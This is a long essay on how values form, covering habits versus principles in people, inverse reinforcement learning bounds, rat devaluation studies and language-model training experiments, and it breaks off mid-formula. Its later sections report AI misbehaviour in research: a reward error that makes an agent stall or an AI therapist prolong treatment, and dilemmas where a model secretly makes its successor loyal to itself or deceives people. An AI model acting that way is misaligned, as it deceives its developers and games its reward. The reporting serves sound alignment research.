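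The principle a person forms from her habits can depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose someone likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them and panics when one is near, all with equal strength. If she grows up where spiders are rare, she merges the two likings into "I like spiders", and when she later moves somewhere full of them, she keeps the principle and treats her panic as an exception. If she had met real spiders from the start, her panic would have helped shape the principle, and she might have settled on "spiders are quite interesting, but they frighten me". Her three reactions are the same in both cases, but several principles may fit a person's habits about equally well, so even a perfect record of the habits may not be enough to predict which one she will adopt.

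Ruthenis also has to say which habits count as values. Most people have a way of folding blankets, but few would call it a value. Ruthenis accepts that it is one, though so weak that it has almost no effect on the outcome. This is consistent, but it uses "value" as broadly as shard theory does. It also doesn't explain why working out a habit's purpose should make anyone care about that purpose. The camper example doesn't show this, because the camper already wanted not to be eaten.

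### Whether the old goals would agree

Several commenters doubted that an agent's existing goals would survive this process, or even allow it. One asked why a person's concern for other people would ever support a merged plan in which people die. Ruthenis replied that in an advanced agent, the planner's interpretation of the concern has more influence than the concern itself, just as a camper who knows that a forest has no predators ignores her alarm at a crunching sound. But the camper can ignore her alarm because the life it protects is safe, whereas people die in the merged plan, and this difference weakens the comparison.

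Another commenter argued that an agent planning for one of its old goals would foresee the merger and try to prevent it. Ruthenis thinks ordinary planning is too narrow for this. Someone running from certain death thinks about how to get away, not about whether moral philosophy might one day talk her out of running. The drive to merge goals might also be in place before the agent is clever enough to resist it. But Ruthenis concedes that some people do resist, either by distrusting any abstract argument about the greater good and keeping to fixed rules, or by refusing to make their values consistent at all. Compilation can therefore stop at any point, and how far a person takes it depends on how strong her urge to merge goals is compared with the goals she would have to give up.

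### Old values as special cases

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a similar change, but one that starts with values a person already has. He defines systematization as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. In one of his human examples, which closely resembles the hiker's case, a person's many separate worries about people harming nature become a single identity as an environmentalist.

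Simplicity favours fewer and broader values, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping the values a person already has. He would like to measure both, and the example of the thousand habits gives a rough idea of how that might work. Each exception the hiker keeps adds 10 bits to the description of her habits. If giving up a habit feels as bad to her as 15 bits of extra description, she will keep all 30 exceptions. If it feels only as bad as 5, she will drop them and live by the 40-bit principle. Ngo thinks utilitarians, who aim above all to maximize welfare, care far more about simplicity than conservatism. They begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but accept conclusions that most people reject. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it helps.

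Values can also change from general to particular, which Ngo calls concretization. A person who cares about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about a few friends. In that case the broad value came first. The two processes can also work together. If someone has brought all but one of her values under a single principle, she now has to keep the remaining one as a separate exception, and she may drop it.

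Ngo's account bears less directly on the dispute about origins than Ruthenis's does. Ngo's systematization starts with existing values, whereas Ruthenis's compilation starts with heuristics, which may involve no caring. A defender of the specification-first account could therefore accept everything Ngo says and add that the first values were inborn.

### Why anyone would systematize

The sharpest objection to Ngo came from Ruthenis, who had by then given up the explanation in *Value Formation*. Suppose a person values three things, and some simpler fourth thing would generate all of them. Ruthenis argues that because she cares about the three, she has no reason to rewrite herself to care about the fourth. At most she would use it as a shortcut for quick decisions, and occasionally check that it still served the three. A preference for simplicity would have to be stronger than the values it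 was simplifying, and Ruthenis points out that having no values at all would be simplest.

Ruthenis now prefers an explanation based on levels of description. People think about individuals, then about groups, then about whole economies. A value at one level implies a value at the next:

$$u'(y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(x) \mid y\,],$$

where $u(x)$ is how much a person values the detailed state $x$, and $u'(y)$ is how much she should value the broad state $y$ on account of the details it makes likely. Suppose she cares only whether her grandmother is happy, which counts as 1 if so and 0 if not. If her grandmother has an 80% chance of being happy when the economy is good and a 50% chance when it is bad, a good economy is worth 0.3 more to her than a bad one. Because there are fewer things to think about at the higher level, many particular values turn into a few general ones. An ideal agent would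 remember that she wanted the good economy for her grandmother's sake. People forget, and after years of thinking about economies they may come to value prosperity for its own sake.

Ngo agrees that forgetting is probably part of the explanation, but thinks a stronger reason is that old values are often too vague to use. A person who follows the rules "don't lie" and "don't be cruel" has no procedure for cases where the truth would be cruel, and she may not be sure what counts as lying. A more general value can resolve both problems. Ruthenis replied that people in such cases hesitate and then choose, so they must have some way of weighing one rule against the other. Ngo thinks this only moves the vagueness into the weights, because conflicts are a small part of what the rules cover and a slight change in the weights could reverse the answer.

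A third participant in the discussion asked why vagueness is a problem, since people often do whatever feels right at the moment and no one makes them reconcile their choices afterwards. Someone else added that a person can settle a conflict by making an exception for that case. Chess experts improve in this way, as their rules become more detailed, harder to state and full of exceptions. In the hiker's table, each new exception would add 10 bits, so practice can lengthen the description of a good judge's values. Ngo himself notes that people seldom try to systematize their taste in food. According to another comment, even moral systematizing may be mainly a habit of educated Westerners, who learned from science to look for one rule behind many cases.

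The participant who asked about vagueness also suggested several motives for stating values as simple principles. People can reason explicitly only about values simple enough to put into words. Moral philosophers compete to find simple theories that match as many intuitions as possible. In ordinary life, people want others to see that they have the right values, and a simple value is easier to recognize. These motives are plausible, but a person can state a principle without living by it. Another commenter makes this point by comparing a stated principle to a map of a person's values. If the map is inaccurate, the person can still follow it, but she will probably feel bad because she is acting against values she still has.

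The regret would be good evidence that her principle was only a summary. But *Value Formation* suggests that when a person lives by a merged value for long enough, she forms new habits around it, and the rewards that would once have strengthened her old habits strengthen the new ones instead. After ten years of buying yachts, the vain man may no longer be fond of cars at all. His new habits would then come from a principle that his old habits produced. This answers the worry about maps better than either theory of motives does, though nobody in these discussions measures how often it happens.

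### A narrow channel from the genes

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* reverses the direction, placing the compression before birth. It argues that evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels, perhaps like those connecting Byrnes's steering subsystem to the rest of the brain, so that a tiny genetic change could alter one kind of behaviour locally. If fully describing what moves a person would take a list of $n$ numbers, the channels reduce it to a much shorter list of $k$, and her values are low-dimensional because her behaviour depends only on those $k$ numbers. The reduction loses information, which might explain why people's values are inconsistent, but it also leaves an observer with less to learn.

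The discussion of *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* contains an earlier form of the argument. The genome is small, so the generators of human values that can't come from the environment should amount to at most tens or hundreds of things about as complex as a crude face detector. One commenter asked whether this contradicts the common view among AI alignment researchers that human values are very complex. The two views are compatible if simple generators can produce complex values, but then we can infer little from the genome's small size about how hard the values are to learn.

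The bottleneck argument tries to put a number on the difficulty, using a theorem about learning from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a program could learn a task by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features that the program already knows how to measure. For a driver, the features might include which lane she is in and whether she has just hit another car. The program doesn't know the weights, so it looks for a way of behaving that produces nearly the same long-run total of each feature as hers. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program will do no more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the expert if it has seen

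$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. As before, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these numbers:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ (looking about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

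*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* concludes that nobody will ever teach complex values to a machine if they need at least 20 billion demonstrations, but that a bottleneck would cut the number by a factor of about 200.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, but it gives no reason to think that a million would be too few. Showing that complex values are out of reach would require proving a minimum number of demonstrations below which no method could succeed.

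The tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is also much stricter than the 10% margin assumed in the argument, because Abbeel and Ng measure $\varepsilon$ in units of total reward. The reward at each step is at most 1, so when $\gamma$ is 0.99 the total can reach 100, and 0.1 is a thousandth of that. A 10% margin would be $\varepsilon = 10$, which reduces the requirement for 1,000 dimensions from 21 billion demonstrations to about 2.1 million.

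Even this is far more than Abbeel and Ng needed in practice. In one experiment, a program learned from an expert moving around a 128-by-128 grid, with 64 features that might carry rewards. With the looser margin, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few brought the program close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one of the researchers demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes, including hitting as many cars as possible. The program imitated all five recognizably, but the researchers couldn't score it exactly because they had never written down a true reward.

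A later analysis removes most of the supposed advantage of having few dimensions. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire proved that in a nearly identical setting the sufficient number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 multiplies that number by about 1.8, compared with about 177 in Abbeel and Ng's formula. With the strict tolerance, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other sources of error, the newer formula gives roughly 108 million demonstrations for 10 dimensions and 191 million for 1,000. Syed and Schapire believe the same reasoning applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, so the large factor probably came from a loose proof and not from the difficulty of learning many values.

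Human values might still be very hard to learn. Abbeel and Ng's program only has to perform as well as the expert, and they say it may never recover the expert's actual reward function. It also starts with the right features. A program that could already measure fairness, cruelty and wildness would have completed most of the task of learning human values before it saw a demonstration.

### Few dimensions, long descriptions

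In the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a supporter cited language models in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly, apparently along one or a few directions in the network's internal activity. If a single direction can make a model better or worse in many ways, its morality might be simple. A critic replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. One number can pick out the concept in the model only because the rest of the network already contains it.

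The supporter conceded that the concept must be spread across the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but thought it still couldn't be very large. Some of these models have 8 billion weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes at one byte each and store a great deal besides morality. This does limit the concept's size, but the limit is loose, since 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits. A concept can also have only one dimension and still take a long description. The hiker's liking for a place might depend only on how wild it is, yet she could still need a lifetime of walking to judge wildness.

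Another critic doubted that a short reward function keeps values simple. What a person learns depends on her experiences as well as on what rewards her. If a learning procedure $A$ turns a reward function $r$ and a history of experience $D$ into values $V$, then

$$L(V) \lesssim L(r) + L(A) + L(D).$$

The genome limits the first two terms, but the third covers everything that has happened to her. A few simple drives could therefore lead to values far too complicated for any genome to describe. Byrnes's estimates of the sizes of the reward circuits and of adult likings also suggest this. The critic thinks any good learner already has to favour simple solutions, so if human values are somewhat simple, their simplicity may not come from the genetic channel at all.

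Research on artificial agents supports part of the bottleneck idea. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) forced the internal representations of reinforcement learning agents through a fixed, narrow projection. They prove, under an assumption about how the value function depends on those representations, that the agent loses nothing it needs if the projection has more dimensions than the value function. But these value functions are not things the agents care about. The projection also does no harm here because the value function was already low-dimensional, so the result does not show that a narrow projection can make a value function low-dimensional.

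*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test. Researchers could ask people to choose between pairs of options that involve their values, and measure how well they can predict the remaining choices as they collect more answers. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions should improve quickly and then level off after roughly 150 answers. The formulas behind that figure give only the rate at which the number of answers grows with the number of dimensions, $k$, so they don't single out 150. A clear levelling off would still suggest that people's answers vary in only a few ways. It would not show whether this is because genes had only a few channels for shaping values, because parents and schools teach a few principles, or because people had already simplified their own values before being asked.

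## What carries over to new situations

The hiker's table of habits and the principle that summarises it agree on every case in the table, so only a new case can show which of them guides her. Suppose she always turns uphill at a certain fork, and the uphill path leads to a lake. Then she hears, before setting out, that a landslide has drained the lake. If she has only a habit, she will turn uphill as usual. If she wants to be near water, she will turn downhill to the river, although nobody has ever rewarded her for going that way. Unlike a habit, a value leads her to a new action that serves the same end when circumstances change.

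### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

Psychologists have used a version of this test since 1981, when Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*). They then gave some of the rats pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until the rats lost their appetite for the pellets. Other rats got pellets and injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed it less.

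The lever delivered no pellets during this test. As *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* explains, a rat that earned a pellet and found it disgusting could learn on the spot to stop pressing. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. The rats in 1981 had therefore been pressing to get pellets, not only because pressing had been rewarded before.

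Psychologists expected that an action repeated often enough in the same setting would become a response to the setting itself, so that a well-practised rat would keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. Some experiments support this theory. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats learned to press a lever that slid out at the start of each trial. After one session, they pressed less if they had already eaten their fill of the reward, but within six sessions, being full no longer reduced their pressing.

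Other rats stayed sensitive to the reward's value for much longer. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports that rats with extensive training still responded less for a reward that had lost its value. Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions and still pressed less when they had just drunk some. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of this research, notes that many studies found no habits even after extensive training. Task details, such as a lever that suddenly appears, may matter as much as the amount of practice.

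A rat that keeps pressing for food when it is less hungry may still expect the food to be good, so persistence alone does not prove that it is acting out of habit. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. The others apparently had not learned that pellets are less enjoyable when they are less hungry. In the salt experiment, by contrast, a cue became attractive as soon as the rats' bodies needed salt.

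### The same test in people

It has been even harder to show that practice turns people's goals into habits. The best-known positive result comes from Tricomi and colleagues, whose participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos when certain patterns appeared on a screen. One group trained for a day and another for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and saw the patterns again without earning any food. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

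Three teams then failed to reproduce the difference. De Wit and colleagues tried twice in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Pool and colleagues tried at several sites, and Gera and colleagues tested participants in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments with a different test. Pressing a key at first made a reward more likely, then less likely. People who had practiced for three days cut back just as much as people who had practiced less.

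Pool's and Gera's teams noticed that most of their participants had not adjusted at all, even after one day. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, since they could save their winnings for later rather than eat them during the test.

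To check, they replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students earned diamonds and gold bars of equal value, 55 of them training for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then told them by message that gold would now reduce their earnings. Both groups pressed much less for gold, and the size of the drop did not differ reliably between them. Practice seems, if anything, to have made the students more flexible. When the researchers sorted them by how far they had adjusted, 40 of the 52 who trained for three days fell into the more sensitive group, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

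Students who adjusted less also tended to show a smaller difference in how much they liked the two rewards (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations in Pool's data (0.20) and Gera's (0.28). These correlations are too small to explain most of the differences between people, but they suggest that some apparent habits were deliberate attempts to get something the person still wanted.

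People also have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the response they had practised when they had to answer very quickly, but chose correctly when they had more time. The hiker could have both a habit of turning uphill and a love of water, and which one determines her route may depend on whether she stops to think at the fork.

The rat results fit poorly with one part of the heuristics-first account. In Pope and Turner's story, the baby has reflexes first and comes to care about juice later. The rats with the sliding lever changed in the opposite direction. They took account of the food's value after one session but not after more sessions, so their habit began as a way of getting food. Pope and Turner could answer that these rats already liked sweet food and could already plan, while the baby still had to learn to plan. That is reasonable, but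 it limits their story to the beginning of life, and many adult habits probably also began as ways of getting something.

### Passing on the goal or the behaviour

In artificial agents, a researcher can copy a goal into a new learner without copying any behaviour, and then test whether goals or behaviours transfer better to new situations. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) did this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, using the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues. Each agent started out behaving at random and learned only from an internal reward, which a neural network calculated from the agent's whole history so far. Across many lifetimes, a program adjusted the network so that agents earned more of the points the researchers cared about.

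One of their worlds contained three objects. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1 point, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. The values stayed fixed within each lifetime but changed between lifetimes. Under the learned reward, agents tried A and C, avoided B, and then kept returning to whichever of A and C was worth more. In another world, with a hidden goal, the reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured returning to it. Nobody had programmed the agents to be curious, but curiosity was useful in that world.

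Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents' controls, so that the command for left moved them right and the command for up moved them down. New agents with the old reward still learned the task. They also learned it when they had four extra diagonal moves. The reward even worked for agents that used Q-learning, although it had developed with agents that learned by a different method.

For comparison, other agents inherited behaviour instead, through two methods called RL² and MAML. With the original controls, these agents did well from the start, and those trained with RL² did better than agents that inherited only a reward and had to learn everything else. With the controls reversed, agents from both methods did poorly because their inherited behaviour relied on the old commands. The learned reward was as useful as before, because it depended on where an agent ended up and not on which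 command took it there.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. They do not claim that storing knowledge in a reward is always better, since a reward affects behaviour only after the agent has had time to learn. Their test also favours the reward, because agents that inherited it had never used the old controls and so had nothing to unlearn. The controls changed but the objects and the aim did not, so the experiment shows that a goal can carry over when the means of achieving it change, but not that an agent could apply the goal in a world with different objects.

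The agents in *Value Internalization* similarly carried a caregiver's reward into new surroundings, but the badly trained ones walked in loops, since errors in a goal transfer along with it.

### How a small error becomes the worst outcome

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny error of this kind can ruin the result. In their toy world, the best policy is to cycle from the common state (reward 0) through the stepping stone (−1) to the goal ($M$) and back. At each step in the common state, the agent has only a small chance $\varepsilon$ of moving on. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next.

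Now suppose that the agent's learned reward $\hat r$ mixes a little of this value into the true reward $r$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V.$$

Here $V$ is the value function under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture, from 0 (no confusion of means with ends) to 1 (complete confusion). Multiplying $\hat r$ by a positive number or adding a constant would not change what the agent does. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the stone's value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's. If we set the common state's value to 0, the agent's two main options look like this, in average reward per step:

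| $\beta$ | Learned reward for staying on the stone | Learned reward for going round | True reward of the option it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1.00 |

At a share of 0.1, the error does no harm. At 0.2, the agent stays on the stone forever and gets the worst possible result. The change happens abruptly at about 0.13. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a thousand, a share of about 0.002 is enough to cause the same failure. The theorem generalises this to any fixed minimum share above zero. If $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the policy that maximises the learned reward gets a true reward of −1 per step.

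This is the opposite of what the swapped controls showed. An agent that copied a person's route would cross the stone and reach the goal, so in this world inheriting a habit works better than optimising a slightly mistaken value.

An agent could learn such a reward by watching choices like Alice's decision to eat vegetables for her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard learning method, which assumes that people choose each step for its immediate reward, will learn the value function ($\beta = 1$) if it compares single steps and has unlimited data. They point to an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward was high at the top rung, so it stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist whose patient has to resist washing her hands for increasingly long periods. If the therapist's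 learned reward counts each short success, it may get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing her, since she would leave once cured.

Marklund and colleagues admit that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. The game shows that the problem can occur outside the toy world, but not how often it does. In many settings, an agent can repeat the goal easily or cannot linger over the means, so confusing means and goal may do little harm.

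### Happiness in Finland and Costa Rica

Someone watching an agent cross the stone on its way to the goal could not tell whether it valued the stone for its own sake, because it would take the familiar route either way. Ordinary words hide similar differences. In Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander asks which countries are happiest. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful life seems.

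Alexander suggests that a child learns the word "happy" from examples. Her father says that a healthy millionaire with a loving family must be happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in constant pain must be sad. She cannot tell from these examples whether happiness means satisfaction with life or pleasant feelings, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither.

In an example with invented scores out of 10, the millionaire has 9 for both satisfaction and pleasant feelings, and the prisoner has 1 for both. A typical Finn has 8 for satisfaction and 6 for feelings, and a typical Costa Rican has 6 and 8. A child whose concept of happiness gives satisfaction 70% of the weight rates the Finn at 7.4 and the Costa Rican at 6.6. A child who gives it 30% rates the Finn at 6.6 and the Costa Rican at 7.4. Both children give the millionaire and the prisoner the same ratings, so they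 might not notice for years that they mean different things by "happy".

Alexander thinks moral principles behave in the same way, but to a greater degree. Under nearly every moral system, charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But taking a theory based only on pleasure to its extreme might mean filling the universe with drugged rats, which would be abominable under a religious morality. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. He doubts that his original comparison, between arm strength and grip strength, fits this case, since people with very strong arms still have fairly strong grips.

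Moral systems can also diverge within one person. Someone who tries to follow several at once has no trouble in situations where they agree. Where they disagree, every option seems wrong to her, because each abandons something she cared about. One reader of the essay concluded that people should stay in situations where several moral systems agree. This is sensible for anyone who has the choice, but new technology can put people in situations where the systems disagree, whether they like it or not.

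If people abstract their values from familiar cases, as in the heuristics-first account, there may be no fact about how a value applies to a very unfamiliar one. An earlier standard, as in the specification-first account, would be no clearer in such cases. Natural selection favoured ancestors who chose well in situations that actually arose, and two inborn drives that led to the same choices in all of those situations would have done equally well.

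### Did evolution succeed with people?

For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that wanting sex served much the same purpose as wanting children. Contraception separated the two, and large numbers of people chose sex without children. This is the standard example of evolution failing to make people want genetic fitness, which is its "goal" only in a loose sense. Sex is like the stepping stone in the toy world. Selection made it rewarding because of what it led to, and people found a way to get the reward without taking the next step.

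The usual explanation is that evolution could attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or a youthful face. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century, so evolution could not have made anyone want it. Learning that an attractive person is infertile doesn't generally make them less attractive, which suggests that sexual desire depends on cues such as a youthful face rather than on the fertility they once indicated.

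Social status seems to be a counterexample. People plan for decades to become respected scientists or musicians, in professions that did not exist when the human brain evolved. The signs of status differ between cultures and keep changing, and people even seek a reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. On this argument, evolution did surprisingly well, because it somehow connected people's ability to plan with an abstract concept that each of them has to learn, and the connection lasted after cities, money and computers appeared.

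Byrnes doubts that people need a concept of status to seek it in new situations. He imagines Bob, who at lunch wants to sit with the popular children and at dinner dreams of being a film star. An observer can call both desires status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. Byrnes thinks approval reward could make each prospect attractive separately, once learning had extended that reward from in-person meetings to similar situations such as online praise. This would still be impressive transfer, but the mechanism works through other people's feelings, and Byrnes sees no way to extend it to genetic fitness.

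A more basic objection is that evolution was not aiming at status. Any creature shaped by selection will want something, and an observer can find a pattern in its wants afterwards and call that the target. The process would count as a success only if it produced a goal that someone had specified beforehand. Evolutionary theory defines fitness independently of what people want, and contraception shows that people depart from it. Nobody has given a comparable definition of status, so it is hard to say whether modern people still pursue the same goal or whether the meaning of "status" has changed to fit their behaviour.

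The desire for status can also be used to explain opposite choices. If a man spends the evening with friends, he is improving his standing among them, and if he works late instead, he is after a promotion. Defenders reply, correctly, that the idea still rules out many actions that would gain him no respect, but this is a weak prediction. The desire still works in schools, armies and companies, but they are not an independent test, because people who wanted status built them full of ranks and prizes.

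Whether contraception is a failure depends on what was supposed to carry over. It is a failure if values are the design specification and that specification is fitness. Dearnaley's version of the specification-first account identifies values with the evolved preferences themselves. By that standard much has carried over, because people still want sex, company and respect, and many still plan their lives around having children. On the heuristics-first account, success means that a person finds new ways to get what she has come to care about, whatever selection favoured. A couple who use contraception because they want closeness but no baby this year meet that standard, as did the rats that stopped pressing for spoiled pellets.

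## Where the values of language models come from

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in their training text, or in when they are trained on it, and compare how the copies behave. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on people, because it would require raising the same child twice with one lesson changed.

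### How a model acquires its conduct

Training begins with prediction. During pretraining, a model works through hundreds of billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts its weights so that each next token surprises it less. In symbols, it reduces

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If seven out of ten stories about a threatened computer have it fight back, a model that predicts well will give that continuation a probability of about 0.7. It has learned what computers do in stories, much as Millidge's child learns what honour is before she wants it.

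Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers the way they want. The learning rule stays the same, but the text now shows how one character behaves. In a further stage, called preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

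Developers can also write down in advance the values they want. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants its model Claude to have. Unlike evolutionary fitness, a design specification like this is something the learner can read. It has no effect until developers turn it into training data, for example by having a model write stories or answers that follow it.

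### Reading about well-behaved machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's conduct depends on the text about AI in its training data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's added text and well in the other's.

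The researchers then presented dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, but not those in another 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
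|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the results of 45% and 51% may reflect random choice as much as a tendency to behave badly. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain as random choice, and the good conduct carried over to situations that the documents had not described. The effect also persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on documents about good AIs still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

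Surprisingly, after the later training, the model whose early training included stories of bad conduct behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad conduct may make such conduct easier for later training to target. So a model's training text affects its behavior, but the model does not simply copy the average machine described there.

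### Early lessons and late ones

Tice and colleagues also found that the timing of the good examples made little difference. After post-training, a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its initial training chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that saw them throughout. If that is generally true, developers can add values to a model that has already learned almost everything else.

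Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution and had a separate model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set, judging each document by the constitution. They trained one model with 3 billion weights on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, another on the same comments only near the end, and a third without them. They then trained all three on the same 300,000 conversations.

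Minder and colleagues worked out how each model ranked 16 values from its choices in many dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting the fraud favours truthfulness, while hiding it keeps the drug available to patients. The model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models with late comments or none favoured learning and creativity. Late comments did not make risky choices, such as deceiving someone, less frequent, but early comments did, by 19 percentage points compared with late comments and 18 compared with none.

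The two teams may disagree because their tests differed. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since the advantage of early comments in the dilemmas grew with scale, from only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text, and Tice's models were larger still. Tice's invented documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices much like those in the questions, so a model could do well by learning that AI assistants take the safe option. Minder's training never targeted the dilemmas, in which the model had to weigh truthfulness against care, both good things. When Minder's team tested resistance to prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, late comments worked at least as well as early ones. A narrow lesson may be easy to add late, while a ranking of values may need to develop alongside everything else the model learns.

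Early exposure was not sufficient either, because the advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the later conversations matched the earlier comments in style and outlook. Minder and colleagues describe this as binding the assistant to a character that the model had already learned to imitate. On this view, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and later training determines which one answers the user. In one check, the researchers removed every later conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article 21% as often as usual, while the model without comments never cited it.

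That check shows that knowledge from pretraining survived, but a model can cite an article without holding the values in it. The check also gives only weak support to Minder's claim that later training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. A model cannot cite an article it has never encountered, but it might still learn to act as the article requires.

### Opinions picked up along the way

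In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed models through the stages after pretraining. They use "value" more loosely than others in this dispute, to mean the share of a model's answers that support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic such as immigration. They asked models from two families 550 questions on 11 topics and repeated the questions as training went on.

Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. After a model with 3 billion weights was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. WildChat is a set of real users' conversations with an older chatbot, and about 72% of the relevant answers in it were neutral. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it was trained on Alpaca, an artificial set in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Developers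 normally use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so the model picked up opinions that nobody had meant to teach it.

Preference optimisation with two popular sets of answer pairs did less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since under one method the probability of supporting action on climate change rose by 0.27. They explain the generally small effect by the pairs themselves. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the model reduces

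$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

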